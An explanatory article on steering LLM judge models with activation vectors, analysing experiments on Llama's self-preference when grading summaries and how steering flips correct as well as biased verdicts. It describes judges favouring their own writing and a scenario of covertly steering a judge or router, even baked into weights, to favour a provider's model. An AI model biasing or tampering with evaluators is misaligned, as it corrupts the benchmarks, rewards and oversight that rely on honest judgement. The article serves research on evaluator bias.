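# Steering Language-Model Judgements with Activation Vectors, and the Correct Verdicts Lost on the Way

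## Judge models, preferences and steering vectors

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text. Activation steering changes what the model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Researchers have used the technique to increase or decrease models' tendency to flatter, to refuse requests and, more recently, to favour their own writing when they grade it. In this last use, a vector that overturns biased verdicts can also overturn correct ones.

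A judge model is a language model used to compare two or more answers and pick the best. Developers use judge models to rank systems on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when they train other models, and to help oversee AI systems (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). They use models for this because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as summarising an article, have no answer key.

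### Reading a preference from two tokens

A judge model's prompt usually contains the task, two candidate answers and an instruction to reply with a label. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a news article and two summaries of it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The judge had written one summary, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the other. The researchers hid the authorship in one version of the prompt, where the judge was to reply "1" or "2", and disclosed it in another, where the judge was to reply "Mine" or "Other".

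Since the reply is a single token, a researcher can also read the probability the model gave each possible reply. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not valid replies. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) divides each label's probability by the sum of the two, so the first answer gets 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The same preference in log-odds is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10. Positive log-odds favour the first answer, negative log-odds favour the second, and zero means indifference. Log-odds are useful for steering because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

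Judge models also respond to the order of the answers. Suppose the 0.75 above belonged to the judge's own summary, in first place. When the researcher swaps the two summaries, "1" gets 0.50 and "2" gets 0.30, so the judge's own summary, now in second place, has a share of only 0.375. The judge chose the first summary both times. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, average the two orders, which would give 0.56 here, a faint preference for the judge's own text. They found that swapping the order reversed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. The rates for these older models don't carry over to current ones, but running both orders is still common practice. Barzdukas and colleagues went further and discarded the items on which the order decided the verdict, so their results cover only the steadier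 judgements.

### The residual stream

The model computes those two probabilities from the prompt using a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the end of a judge prompt comes to hold information about both answers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

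Steering works because layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, and a researcher can add a vector in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### Adding a vector, and finding one to add

The whole intervention fits in one line:

h' = h + m·v

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, m is the multiplier and h' is what the next layer receives. A larger m strengthens the steering, and a negative m reverses its direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats where to extract the vector and where to add it as separate choices, but its main test uses the position just before the answer for both. That position matters for a judge that replies with one digit, because the model computes the digit's probability there.

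The most common method for computing v is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Its forerunner, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. Two prompts also differ in incidental ways, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B", one of which matched the behaviour under study. Subtracting one from the other cancels the question's contribution. They tried every layer and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model. Large multipliers made the model's free text noticeably worse,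 so they kept to a modest range. The method is still in use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, builds its vectors from a difference of means.

Barzdukas and colleagues adapted CAA to self-preference by sorting the judge's past verdicts into an unbiased group and a biased group:

v = (mean activation over unbiased verdicts) − (mean activation over biased verdicts)

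With this order of subtraction, a positive multiplier pushes the judge away from its own writing. Reversing the order reverses the vector, so a reported multiplier of "+0.5" is hard to interpret without knowing which order was used. The two groups also involve different articles, unlike the matched pairs of the original method, so the vector includes any accidental difference between the groups that averaging doesn't remove.

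An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose two unbiased verdicts have activations (1, 3) and (3, 5), with mean (2, 4), and two biased verdicts have activations (4, 3) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 3). Then v = (2, 4) − (5, 3) = (−3, 1). Suppose the later layers compute the log-odds of the judge choosing its own answer as the activation's first coordinate minus its second. For a new item with activation h = (5, 4), the log-odds are 5 − 4 = 1, so the judge picks its own answer with probability 0.73.

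| Multiplier | h' | Log-odds for own answer | Probability of choosing own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 4) | +1 | 0.73 |
| +0.5 | (3.5, 4.5) | −1 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | (6.5, 3.5) | +3 | 0.95 |

In this toy model, every item shifts by −2. An item that starts at +0.5 lands at −1.5, so its verdict flips, while an item that starts at +3 lands at +1 and keeps its verdict. Whether the verdict flips depends on how far the item started from zero, not on whether the judge was right to choose itself.

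Real models depart from this straight line. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured log-odds in two mid-sized open models while varying the multiplier m. For small multipliers, the log-odds changed roughly in proportion to m. At larger multipliers, the curve changed direction and then flattened.

An optimised vector, unlike an averaged one, is trained to make a wanted reply more likely. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds an adjustable vector to one layer and specifies a wanted and an unwanted reply for each training prompt. A loss function gives a high score when the wanted reply is improbable or the unwanted reply is probable. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each entry of the vector would affect the loss, adjusts every entry slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In the setup of Barzdukas and colleagues, a judge that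 gives the wanted reply a probability of 0.1 and the unwanted one 0.9 has a loss of about 4.6, and reversing those probabilities lowers it to about 0.2. They ran 20 rounds of gradient descent at layer 14, using items where the judge had most confidently chosen its own summary and outside judges had disagreed.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) optimises vectors for behaviour directly because vectors computed from activation differences may not match the intended behaviour. *Steering Geometry* (2026) also distinguishes methods that compare activations from methods that optimise for behaviour. An optimised vector is tied more closely to the output, but only on the prompts used in the loss. If the judge's verdicts on those prompts are all biased, nothing in the loss discourages the vector from changing correct verdicts.

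### Preference, bias and the correct verdict

A preference is a tendency to choose one option over another. A judge that picks its own answer on 75 items out of 100 has a self-preference, and the term describes only its behaviour. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and graded the text. They don't claim that the model has a notion of itself.

A bias is a preference that departs from quality, so measuring it takes a second number. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, subtract the rate at which the judge's answers really are better from the rate at which it chooses them. If the judge's answers deserve to win 60 times in 100 and it chooses them 75 times, the bias is 15 percentage points. If they deserve to win 75 times, the bias is zero. (The quantity that Barzdukas and colleagues label "self-preference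 bias" is the probability of choosing the judge's own summary minus the probability of choosing the other. In the terms used here that is a preference, and the comparison with quality comes in a separate step.)

A correct verdict is a single choice that matches the gold label. That label may come from the known solution of a maths problem, a human vote or, for summaries, the majority vote of several unrelated models. Zero bias doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. The judge whose answers deserve to win 75 times in 100 could choose its own answer on 60 of those 75 items and on 15 of the other 25. It would then choose itself 75 times, the number it deserves, but 30 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong.

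Chen and colleagues show how much these quantities can differ in one model. They used maths problems on which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it in 86% of cases. The model seldom got the problem wrong, so most of its self-preference was justified even though it was a poor judge of its own mistakes.

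The term "utility" can also be confusing in steering research. Xu and colleagues contrast it with preference and use it to mean that the output is coherent and answers in the requested form. A judge that replies "1" to every question has high utility in this sense but is useless as a judge, so a vector that preserves utility may still turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

### Four outcomes, one of them often missing

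When a judge model compares its own answer with another model's, it can choose either answer and the gold label can favour either one, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from Wataoka and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the counts are unusually complete.

| | Judge chooses its own answer | Judge chooses the other answer |
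|---|---|---|
| Gold label favours the judge's answer | Legitimate self-preference: 1,852 | Unrecognised merit: 108 |
| Gold label favours the other answer | Illegitimate self-preference: 160 | Unbiased agreement: 118 |

Unrecognised merit, a name adapted from Roytburg and colleagues, is the case where the judge wrongly rejects its own better answer. Barzdukas and colleagues list the other three outcomes but not this one. The two self-preference ratios of Chen and colleagues don't count it either, although it lowers their separate figure for judge accuracy. The omission is understandable, since a researcher looking for favouritism has little interest in a judge that is too hard on itself. But it is still an error, and it was not rare here, with 108 cases against 160.

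Leaving it out also distorts the idea of bias. GPT-4 chose itself 2,012 times in these 2,238 comparisons, and the human voters chose GPT-4 1,960 times. Roytburg and colleagues' subtraction gives a bias of about 2 percentage points, because the times GPT-4 wrongly chose itself and the times it wrongly chose the other answer largely cancel. Wataoka and colleagues instead compare how often GPT-4 matched the human vote when voters preferred its answer (94.5%) and when they preferred the other one (42.5%), and report a bias of 52 points. For the same verdicts, the first measure shows how much GPT-4's overall win rate was inflated, and the second shows how much less accurate it was when voters preferred the other answer.

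When steering flips a verdict, it changes the judge's choice but not the gold label, so the verdict moves to the other cell in the same row of the table. Steering away from self-preference corrects illegitimate self-preference, turning it into unbiased agreement, but it also turns legitimate self-preference into unrecognised merit, which is a new error. Reversing the vector's sign reverses both changes. Calculating the judge's accuracy before or after steering requires a count for the fourth cell.

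### What an attack is, and who could carry one out

An attack here means adding a steering vector to a judge model so that its verdicts favour one side for reasons other than quality. For example, a company that uses a judge to decide which of several models should handle a customer's question could bias it towards the company's own product. An engineer trying to remove a bias would use the same operation with the opposite sign on the multiplier, so a published method for removing a bias can also be used to introduce one.

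Either use requires the ability to change a model's activations as it runs, not just see them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box access (also having a limited view of the internals) and white-box access (to weights, activations and gradients). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies the same scale to outside evaluators of the most advanced models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes access to the activations of one chosen layer as the standard setting for steering research. Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama on their own hardware has that access, as does the company behind a closed service, but a customer who can only type prompts into the service does not.

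Xu and colleagues show that adding m·v is mathematically equivalent to changing a bias term, one of the constants stored among a model's weights ("bias" here does not mean favouritism). Someone who steers at every token position could therefore save the change into the model file and pass the file on. The recipient would then run a steered judge without applying a steering vector themselves.

A successful steering attack reveals less about the risk from ordinary users than it may seem to, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026). They prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that a steered model almost surely enters internal states that no prompt could produce, and they warn against treating success with steering as evidence that a closed service is vulnerable. But their theorem concerns exact internal states, and a verdict is only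 one token. A cleverly worded answer might still get a favourable verdict from a judge model through other internal states, which is a separate weakness and needs its own tests.

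## Steering a judge toward and away from its own summaries

In 2025 Matthew Nguyen, Jou Barzdukas, Matthew Bozoukov and Hongyu Fu built a steering vector for self-preference and used it to push one judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both toward and away from its own summaries. Pushing the judge toward them changed a far larger share of verdicts than pushing it away. The researchers adapted much of their method from a 2024 experiment on whether a model can recognise its own writing. That experiment is easier to interpret because it is known who wrote each text.

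### The self-recognition vector

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed Llama3-8b-Instruct one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. On three sets of summaries, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 52% to 61% of comparisons, and on a set of continued texts in 66%. The base model (the version before assistant training) scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length in a separate side-by-side test, the assistant model could still tell its own text from a human's, but it lost most of its ability to tell it from another AI model's.

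To build the vector, they started from 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had judged confidently and correctly. They then asked the model about each text again in a multiple-choice format, balancing how often "A" and "B" meant "me". The model got both texts right in 290 pairs, and the vector is the average difference in activations between its own texts and the human ones.

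Adding this vector at layers 14 to 16, with multipliers of 3 to 6, made the model claim it had written essentially every text. Subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The vector therefore controlled the answer without making the model better at the task, because a model that always claims or always denies authorship is right half the time on a test with equal numbers of its own and human texts.

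To check whether the vector merely made the model say "yes", Ackerman and Panickssery also steered the model on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on this task. Subtracting it had a modest effect at high multipliers, perhaps because "not me" overlaps with other kinds of negation. When they removed the vector's direction from the residual stream entirely, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, which is good evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it answers.

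Their last test, which they call "coloring", is the closest to tampering with a judge. They added the vector only to the tokens of a text as the model read it, not at the answer position. When the model was given two texts, they could change its answer about which one it had written.

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, points out that the 2024 work showed that the vector has a causal role, but not how the model identifies its own text. G. tested the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which recognised its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. It also recognised summaries it had written when instructed to be a librarian (0.89), but not those it had written as a pirate (0.05). G. concludes that the model recognises the way its default assistant character writes.

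The ability is also patchy in newer models. In pilot work reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short German chat messages they had written themselves, and neither called more than 14% of its own messages AI-written.

### Building a vector for preference

Nguyen's group turned from recognition to preference partly because the two seem linked. Barzdukas and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models favour their own text more when they are better at recognising it.

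The group gave the judge 1,000 news articles, each with two 100-word summaries, one by the judge and one by another model or a human. They showed it every pair in both orders and kept a verdict only if the judge chose the same summary both times with a confidence of at least 0.7. They call this figure a log probability, but a log probability can't be above zero, so they presumably mean an ordinary probability. When the other summary was by GPT-3.5, the judge chose its own 77.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, also favoured its own summaries, but the group lacked the computing power to steer it.

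They then paired cases in which Llama had chosen its own summary with cases in which it had chosen GPT-3.5's. For each case, they recorded the residual stream at the last 10 token positions in all 32 layers. At each position and layer, they subtracted the activation for the GPT-3.5 choice from the activation for the Llama choice and averaged the differences over 155 pairs, which gave 320 candidate vectors. A positive multiplier pushes the judge toward its own writing, but Barzdukas and colleagues later used the opposite convention.

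The members of a match came from different articles, and nobody had established which verdicts were correct, so Nguyen's group could only record what the judge chose. Ackerman and Panickssery could check each authorship judgement against who had written the text.

Next came a correction, also borrowed from the 2024 experiment. A difference between two sets of activations may partly reflect the words the model is about to output, such as "A" rather than "B". The group therefore ran simple prompts that told the model to reply "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", "I" or "He", and so on, and computed a "nuisance" vector from the differences. They removed its direction from each candidate by projection:

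v' = v − (v·n)n

Here v is the candidate, n is the nuisance vector scaled to length one, and v·n measures how far v points along n. If v = (4, 2) and n = (0.6, 0.8), then v·n = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, and v' = (4, 2) − (2.4, 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along n. Its length is 2, so dividing by 2 gives the final vector (0.8, −0.6), of length one. After this scaling, the multiplier equals the length of the vector that the researcher adds to the residual stream.

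The projection removes only what the nuisance prompts bring out. Ackerman and Panickssery asked their model for the Roman numeral for one, with "V" as option A and "I" as option B. The model correctly answered B, but it answered A when they added the self-recognition vector at a multiplier of 4. They concluded that the corrected vector still biased the model somewhat toward the letter "A". Nguyen's group reported no such check on the preference vector.

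### The two directions compared

The group tested the vectors by rerunning the judge on its earlier verdicts and counting how many changed. Four of the 320 vectors, from layers 12, 14, 15 and 16, looked promising, and the group tried each with multipliers of 3, 6, 10 and 18.

Adding the layer-12 vector with a multiplier of 18 switched about 85% of the verdicts for GPT-3.5's summary to the judge's own, but subtracting it switched only about 26% of the verdicts for the judge's own summary to GPT-3.5's. Subtraction reduced self-preference noticeably only at the largest multiplier. Adding the vectors from layers 14 to 16 also increased self-preference substantially, but subtracting them had a negligible effect. The group took the layer-12 vector's effect in both directions as evidence that it represented self-preference most faithfully among the vectors they tested.

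The flip rate for attack is more than three times the rate for repair, but the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes, because the judge had chosen its own summaries far more often than GPT-3.5's. The table converts the rates into counts per 100 verdicts, assuming that the tested verdicts had the same 77.5% split and that steering flipped none of them in the unintended direction.

| Direction of push | Verdicts that could flip | Flip rate | Verdicts flipped | Own summary chosen afterwards |
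|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward its own summaries | 22.5 | 85% | 19 | 97 |
| Away from its own summaries | 77.5 | 26% | 20 | 57 |

Steering in either direction changed about the same number of verdicts. Steering toward the judge's own summaries flipped nearly all the verdicts that had favoured the other model, while steering away left about three quarters of the self-choices in place. An attacker could therefore use this vector to make a judge favour itself almost every time, but an engineer could not use it to remove most of the self-choices. If the two models' summaries were equally good, however, the judge should choose its own half the time, and the remaining 57 in 100 would be fairly close to that.

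The difference in rates may come from the verdicts' log-odds before steering. The confidence filter kept only verdicts with log-odds at least 0.85 from zero, and a judge that chooses its own summaries three times in four may well choose them by a wider margin too. Suppose its verdicts for itself sit at +3 and its verdicts for GPT-3.5 at −1.5. Shifting the log-odds by 2 against each verdict would then flip every verdict for GPT-3.5 and none of the others, even though the vector is equally strong in both directions. The group didn't publish the starting log-odds, so we can't tell how much of the asymmetry this explains.

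The multiplier may also be too large. Ackerman and Panickssery's vector also had length one, and at a multiplier of 18 on layer 16 their model answered a question about Roman numerals with nonsense ending in "GOOD GOOD GOOD". They used a different model and layer, so layer 12 of Llama-3.1 may tolerate a multiplier of that size. Xu and colleagues explain such failures by supposing that steering loses its effect on preference as it moves activations outside their usual range.

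Steering can break a model and still be scored as a success. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, which was steered toward accepting changes to itself. At a high multiplier the model kept repeating one phrase, and the language model grading the answers still counted this one as showing the behaviour. Such damage is harder to notice when the verdict is a single token, because one token is too short to show incoherence. Nguyen's group kept the multiplier below the point of incoherence but left tests of reasoning, output quality and unrelated tasks for later.

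Removing a tendency is not always harder than creating one. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same text into a conversation as either the model's own message or the user's, and asked the model who had written it. They then edited eight directions at every layer. In all seven setups, giving the model's own message the values of a user message removed the model's claim to have written it and closed at least 90% of the gap between the two. The reverse edit, which pushed the model to claim a user's message, closed between 9% and 126% of the gap. Removing the claim was therefore more reliable than creating it, though the experiment concerned the marks that separate speakers in a chat, not writing style, and the edit was much more extensive than adding one vector at one layer. For self-preference itself, Barzdukas and colleagues (a group that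 includes all four of the 2025 researchers) later overturned up to 97% of the verdicts that outside judges had marked as biased.

### What the flip rates leave open

Nguyen's group called the judge's choices of its own summaries biased because Llama had scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They acknowledged that the comparison was makeshift. MMLU doesn't test summarization, and a model that knows more law and chemistry than another can still write worse summaries.

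Even if a better benchmark had shown that Llama's summaries deserved to win half the time, it wouldn't have identified which verdicts were wrong, only that at least 27 of every 100 were undeserved choices of Llama's own summary. Steering away from self-preference changed about 20 verdicts in 100. The published figures are consistent with any change in the judge's accuracy from a rise of about 20 percentage points, if all those verdicts had been wrong, to a fall of about 20, if all had been right. The harm done by the attack is uncertain for the same reason, since turning 19 verdicts toward the judge's own summary does harm only where GPT-3.5's summary was better.

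The 85% and 26% are also the best results of a search over many vectors and several multipliers. The group does not describe a separate set of articles for the final test, so both may be somewhat higher than the same vector would achieve on new articles.

### Tilting a router

The group foresaw that others could use their method to bias evaluations toward a chosen model. Their main example was a query router, software that picks a model to answer each customer's question. By steering the judge behind the router, a provider could send more questions, and the revenue from them, to its own model. At the flip rates in the experiment, a model that wins 78 of 100 comparisons without steering would win 97 with it.

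This vector makes Llama favour text by Llama, so it would help only a company whose product is the judge model. A company that sells a different model would need a vector for that model's writing. The group left open whether a judge also favours text by other models from its own developer, which they call family-preference.

A provider that controls the router could also change the routing rule. Steering would be harder to spot, because the prompt and the rule would both look normal to an inspector. The group suggested strict access controls and regular human audits of routing decisions, but conceded that these would be slow and lack rigour.

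There appears to be no public record of anyone steering a judge or a router this way outside an experiment. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a customer sees only the answer from the model the router chose.

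## The experiment that separated biased verdicts from correct ones

In *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, Nguyen's group counted how many verdicts changed under steering but couldn't tell which had been right. In September 2025 the same four researchers, joined by Dani Roytburg and Narmeen Oozeer, published a follow-up experiment (Barzdukas and colleagues, cited earlier for definitions). They first separated biased verdicts from correct ones, then counted the changes in each group. Three of their four vectors overturned 97% of the judge's biased verdicts. Two of those three also overturned about nine in ten of the cases in which the judge had correctly chosen its own summary, and the third overturned about half.

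Whether steering improved the judge depends on how many biased and how many correct verdicts it gave before steering. The researchers report neither those numbers nor the judge's overall accuracy, but an estimate based on their other figures suggests that steering did not improve the judge.

### The summaries and the gold judges

The group took 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of news stories widely used in summarisation research. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 each summarised every story in one sentence of at most 30 words, and Llama then judged each pair of summaries. The group chose GPT-3.5 as the other model because it summarises about as well as Llama, so neither should win most comparisons on merit.

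The differences between two summaries are often slight. For example, one article reports that Edinburgh's trams had started running after six years of disruption and that Scotland's first minister wanted a judge to lead an inquiry. Llama's summary opened with the inquiry and dated the project to 2003, a year the article doesn't mention. GPT-3.5's summary opened with the trams. Llama chose its own summary, but the gold label was GPT-3.5's.

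Three models from other developers supplied the gold labels: Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The summary that at least two of them preferred counted as the better one. The idea comes from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, 2025), which uses outside judgements as a stand-in for true quality, so that a judge's preference for its own writing doesn't count as bias when that writing is good. Chen and colleagues, a different team, used maths problems, which needed no such stand-in. The filter against order effects applied to the gold judges as well as to Llama.

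The gold judges preferred Llama's summary on 48% of the items. With authorship hidden, Llama gave its own summary an average probability of 0.52, as a plot by Barzdukas and colleagues shows. When the prompt disclosed who wrote each summary, the average rose to 0.72.

Disclosure may not explain the whole rise. The published prompt for that setting also contains two requests for the judge to take its own writing preferences into account, which is close to inviting it to favour itself. The prompt also describes the summaries as three or four lines of highlights, although they were single sentences. The group's printed sample items for the same setting use plainer wording, with one summary labelled "your response" and the other "other model's response", so it is unclear which wording produced the average of 0.72.

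The group then sorted Llama's verdicts into illegitimate self-preference (the biased verdicts), legitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement, with no group for unrecognised merit.

### What each vector was built from

For each of the two prompt settings, the researchers built one vector by CAA and one by gradient descent. Each CAA vector is the mean of the unbiased activations minus the mean of the biased ones. The researchers recorded these activations at the last 10 token positions after the model had processed both the prompt and the reply, so they also contain traces of the reply. Nguyen's group had tried to remove such traces with its "nuisance" vector, but the later paper doesn't describe a similar correction.

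The definition of the unbiased group also matters a great deal. Barzdukas and colleagues describe it only as the prompts with unbiased replies, which could mean unbiased agreement, legitimate self-preference or both. Suppose, as a simplification, that the residual stream contained just two numbers for each item. The first is +1 if the judge chose its own summary and −1 if it chose the other. The second is +1 if its own summary was better and −1 if it was worse. The three groups then look like this:

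| Group | Choice | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate self-preference | +1 | −1 |
| Unbiased agreement | −1 | −1 |
| Legitimate self-preference | +1 | +1 |

If the unbiased examples are all cases of unbiased agreement, the vector is (−1, −1) − (+1, −1) = (−2, 0). The gold label favoured GPT-3.5 in both groups, so quality cancels and only the judge's choice remains. Adding this vector would push the judge to pick the other summary. If the unbiased examples are all cases of legitimate self-preference, the vector is (+1, +1) − (+1, −1) = (0, 2), so the choice cancels and only quality remains. An equal mixture of the two gives (−1, 1). Real activations are far messier, but whatever the two groups share on average still cancels in any difference of means.

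For the optimised vectors, the group minimised this loss:

L = −log P(Y₊) − log(1 − P(Y₋))

Y₊ is the wanted reply, Y₋ is the unwanted reply, and P(Y₊) is the probability the steered judge gives Y₊. The researchers took training prompts only from the biased group, ranking its items by how strongly the judge had preferred its own summary and keeping the top fifth. For each item kept, Y₊ was the label of GPT-3.5's summary and Y₋ was the label of Llama's. They optimised vectors at layers 14, 15 and 16, which had performed best.

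This loss does not penalise a vector for overturning correct verdicts. A vector that made the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary with a probability of 0.99 on every item would have a loss of about 0.02 on the training prompts, which is almost perfect, but it would turn every case of legitimate self-preference into an error. Gradient descent might happen to find a more discriminating vector, but nothing in the training favours one. The group could have added correct verdicts to the training prompts, with the judge's original reply as the target.

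The method can work from very few examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on a single prompt changed behaviours such as refusal across many other prompts. Broad generalisation is usually the aim for a behaviour like refusal, but a vector against self-preference has to generalise to other biased verdicts without changing correct ones.

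### The two alternatives to steering

The group compared the vectors with two simpler remedies. For one, they added a paragraph to the prompt telling the judge that evaluators tend to prefer their own output. They asked it to watch for this bias, but still to choose its own response if that was objectively better.

The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which retrains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The preferred reply was always the gold judges' choice. The group trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for three passes through the data, using the prompt that hides authorship.

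Barzdukas and colleagues trained the judge with DPO on examples from all three groups, so whenever the judge already agreed with the gold label, training rewarded it for keeping that verdict. The optimised vectors lacked this information because they were trained only on biased verdicts. The comparison therefore mixes the difference between steering and retraining with a difference in training data. Training an optimised vector on all three groups would have separated the two.

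### The flip rates

The table shows the share of verdicts in each group that flipped. Flips in the first column of numbers are corrections, and flips in the other two are new errors.

| Intervention | Biased verdicts | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, authorship disclosed | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| CAA, authorship hidden | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Optimised, authorship disclosed | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
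| Optimised, authorship hidden | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The CAA vectors' effects are the easiest to interpret. When the judge had chosen its own summary, the vectors nearly always switched the verdict to GPT-3.5's, whether or not the judge had been right. With authorship disclosed, they overturned 97% of the wrong choices and 93% of the right ones. When the judge had already chosen GPT-3.5's summary, they mostly left the verdict unchanged.

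The optimised vector for hidden authorship corrected just as many biased verdicts and did less harm to legitimate self-preference. But it also flipped half of the unbiased agreement cases, pushing the judge towards its own summary where it had rightly rejected that summary. The vector therefore did more than discourage self-preference.

All these figures are for a multiplier of 0.1, though the group tested values from −0.5 to +0.5. The multiplier of 18 that Nguyen's group used isn't comparable, because their vectors had length one and the later paper doesn't give the lengths of its vectors.

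In their workshop abstract, Barzdukas and colleagues call the losses a "countervailing instability" and a key limitation. The sample items in the full paper make steering look more successful than the table does. The paper shows one item from each of the three groups, steered with the CAA vector for disclosed authorship, and the biased verdict flips while the two correct ones stay the same. In the table, only 7 in 100 cases of legitimate self-preference survived that vector.

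### From flips to accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of verdicts that match the gold label. The change in accuracy is the share of errors corrected minus the share of correct verdicts lost:

change = (b × f_b) − (a × f_a) − (l × f_l)

where b, a and l are the shares of biased verdicts, unbiased agreement and legitimate self-preference, and each f is the flip rate in that group. The formula leaves out unrecognised merit, for which the researchers report no flip rate.

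In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, 25 are biased, 35 are unbiased agreement and 40 are legitimate self-preference, so the judge starts with 75 correct. The CAA vector for disclosed authorship would correct 97% of the biased verdicts (24.25), but it would lose 20% of the cases of unbiased agreement (7) and 93% of the cases of legitimate self-preference (37.2). That is a net loss of 19.95 correct verdicts, which leaves about 55.

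| Intervention | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts lost | Accuracy afterwards | Break-even share of biased verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, authorship disclosed | 24.3 | 44.2 | 55 | 37% |
| CAA, authorship hidden | 24.3 | 42.9 | 56 | 36% |
| Optimised, authorship disclosed | 5.8 | 60.3 | 21 | 78% |
| Optimised, authorship hidden | 24.3 | 36.3 | 63 | 33% |
| DPO | 12.3 | 7.2 | 80 | 16% |

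Only DPO improves the judge's accuracy on this mix, although it corrects half as many biased verdicts as the best vectors do. The paper's abstract ranks steering well above DPO because it compares them only on biased verdicts.

A judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary, without reading either one, would be right 60 times in 100 on the invented mix, since the gold label favours GPT-3.5 in all 25 biased cases and all 35 cases of agreement. Llama is less accurate than that with either CAA vector.

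The last column shows how common biased verdicts must be before an intervention does more good than harm. The calculation assumes the two correct groups are the same size. If c is the average of their two flip rates, the break-even share is c / (c + f_b). For the CAA vector with authorship disclosed, c is (0.20 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.565, and the break-even share is 0.565 / (0.565 + 0.97), or about 0.37, so the vector does more harm than good if fewer than about 37% of these verdicts are biased.

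For CAA, the threshold also depends heavily on which kind of correct verdict is more common. It would fall to 17% if all the correct verdicts were cases of agreement, and rise to 49% if they were all legitimate self-preference. CAA does the least damage to a judge whose own answers rarely deserve to win, such as a weak model grading its answers against those of a much stronger one. DPO's threshold stays between 14% and 18% whatever the mix of correct verdicts.

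### Estimating the real mix

The averages reported with authorship hidden give a first indication of the real proportions. If the judge's choices matched its average probability, it chose its own summary in 52 cases out of 100. The gold judges also preferred GPT-3.5's summary in 52 out of 100. Both totals include the biased verdicts. The rest of the judge's self-choices are legitimate self-preference, and the rest of the gold judges' choices for GPT-3.5 are unbiased agreement, so these two correct groups should be about equal in size.

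This is only approximate, because an average probability isn't a count of verdicts. A judge that gave its own summary a probability of 0.6 on every item would choose it every time.

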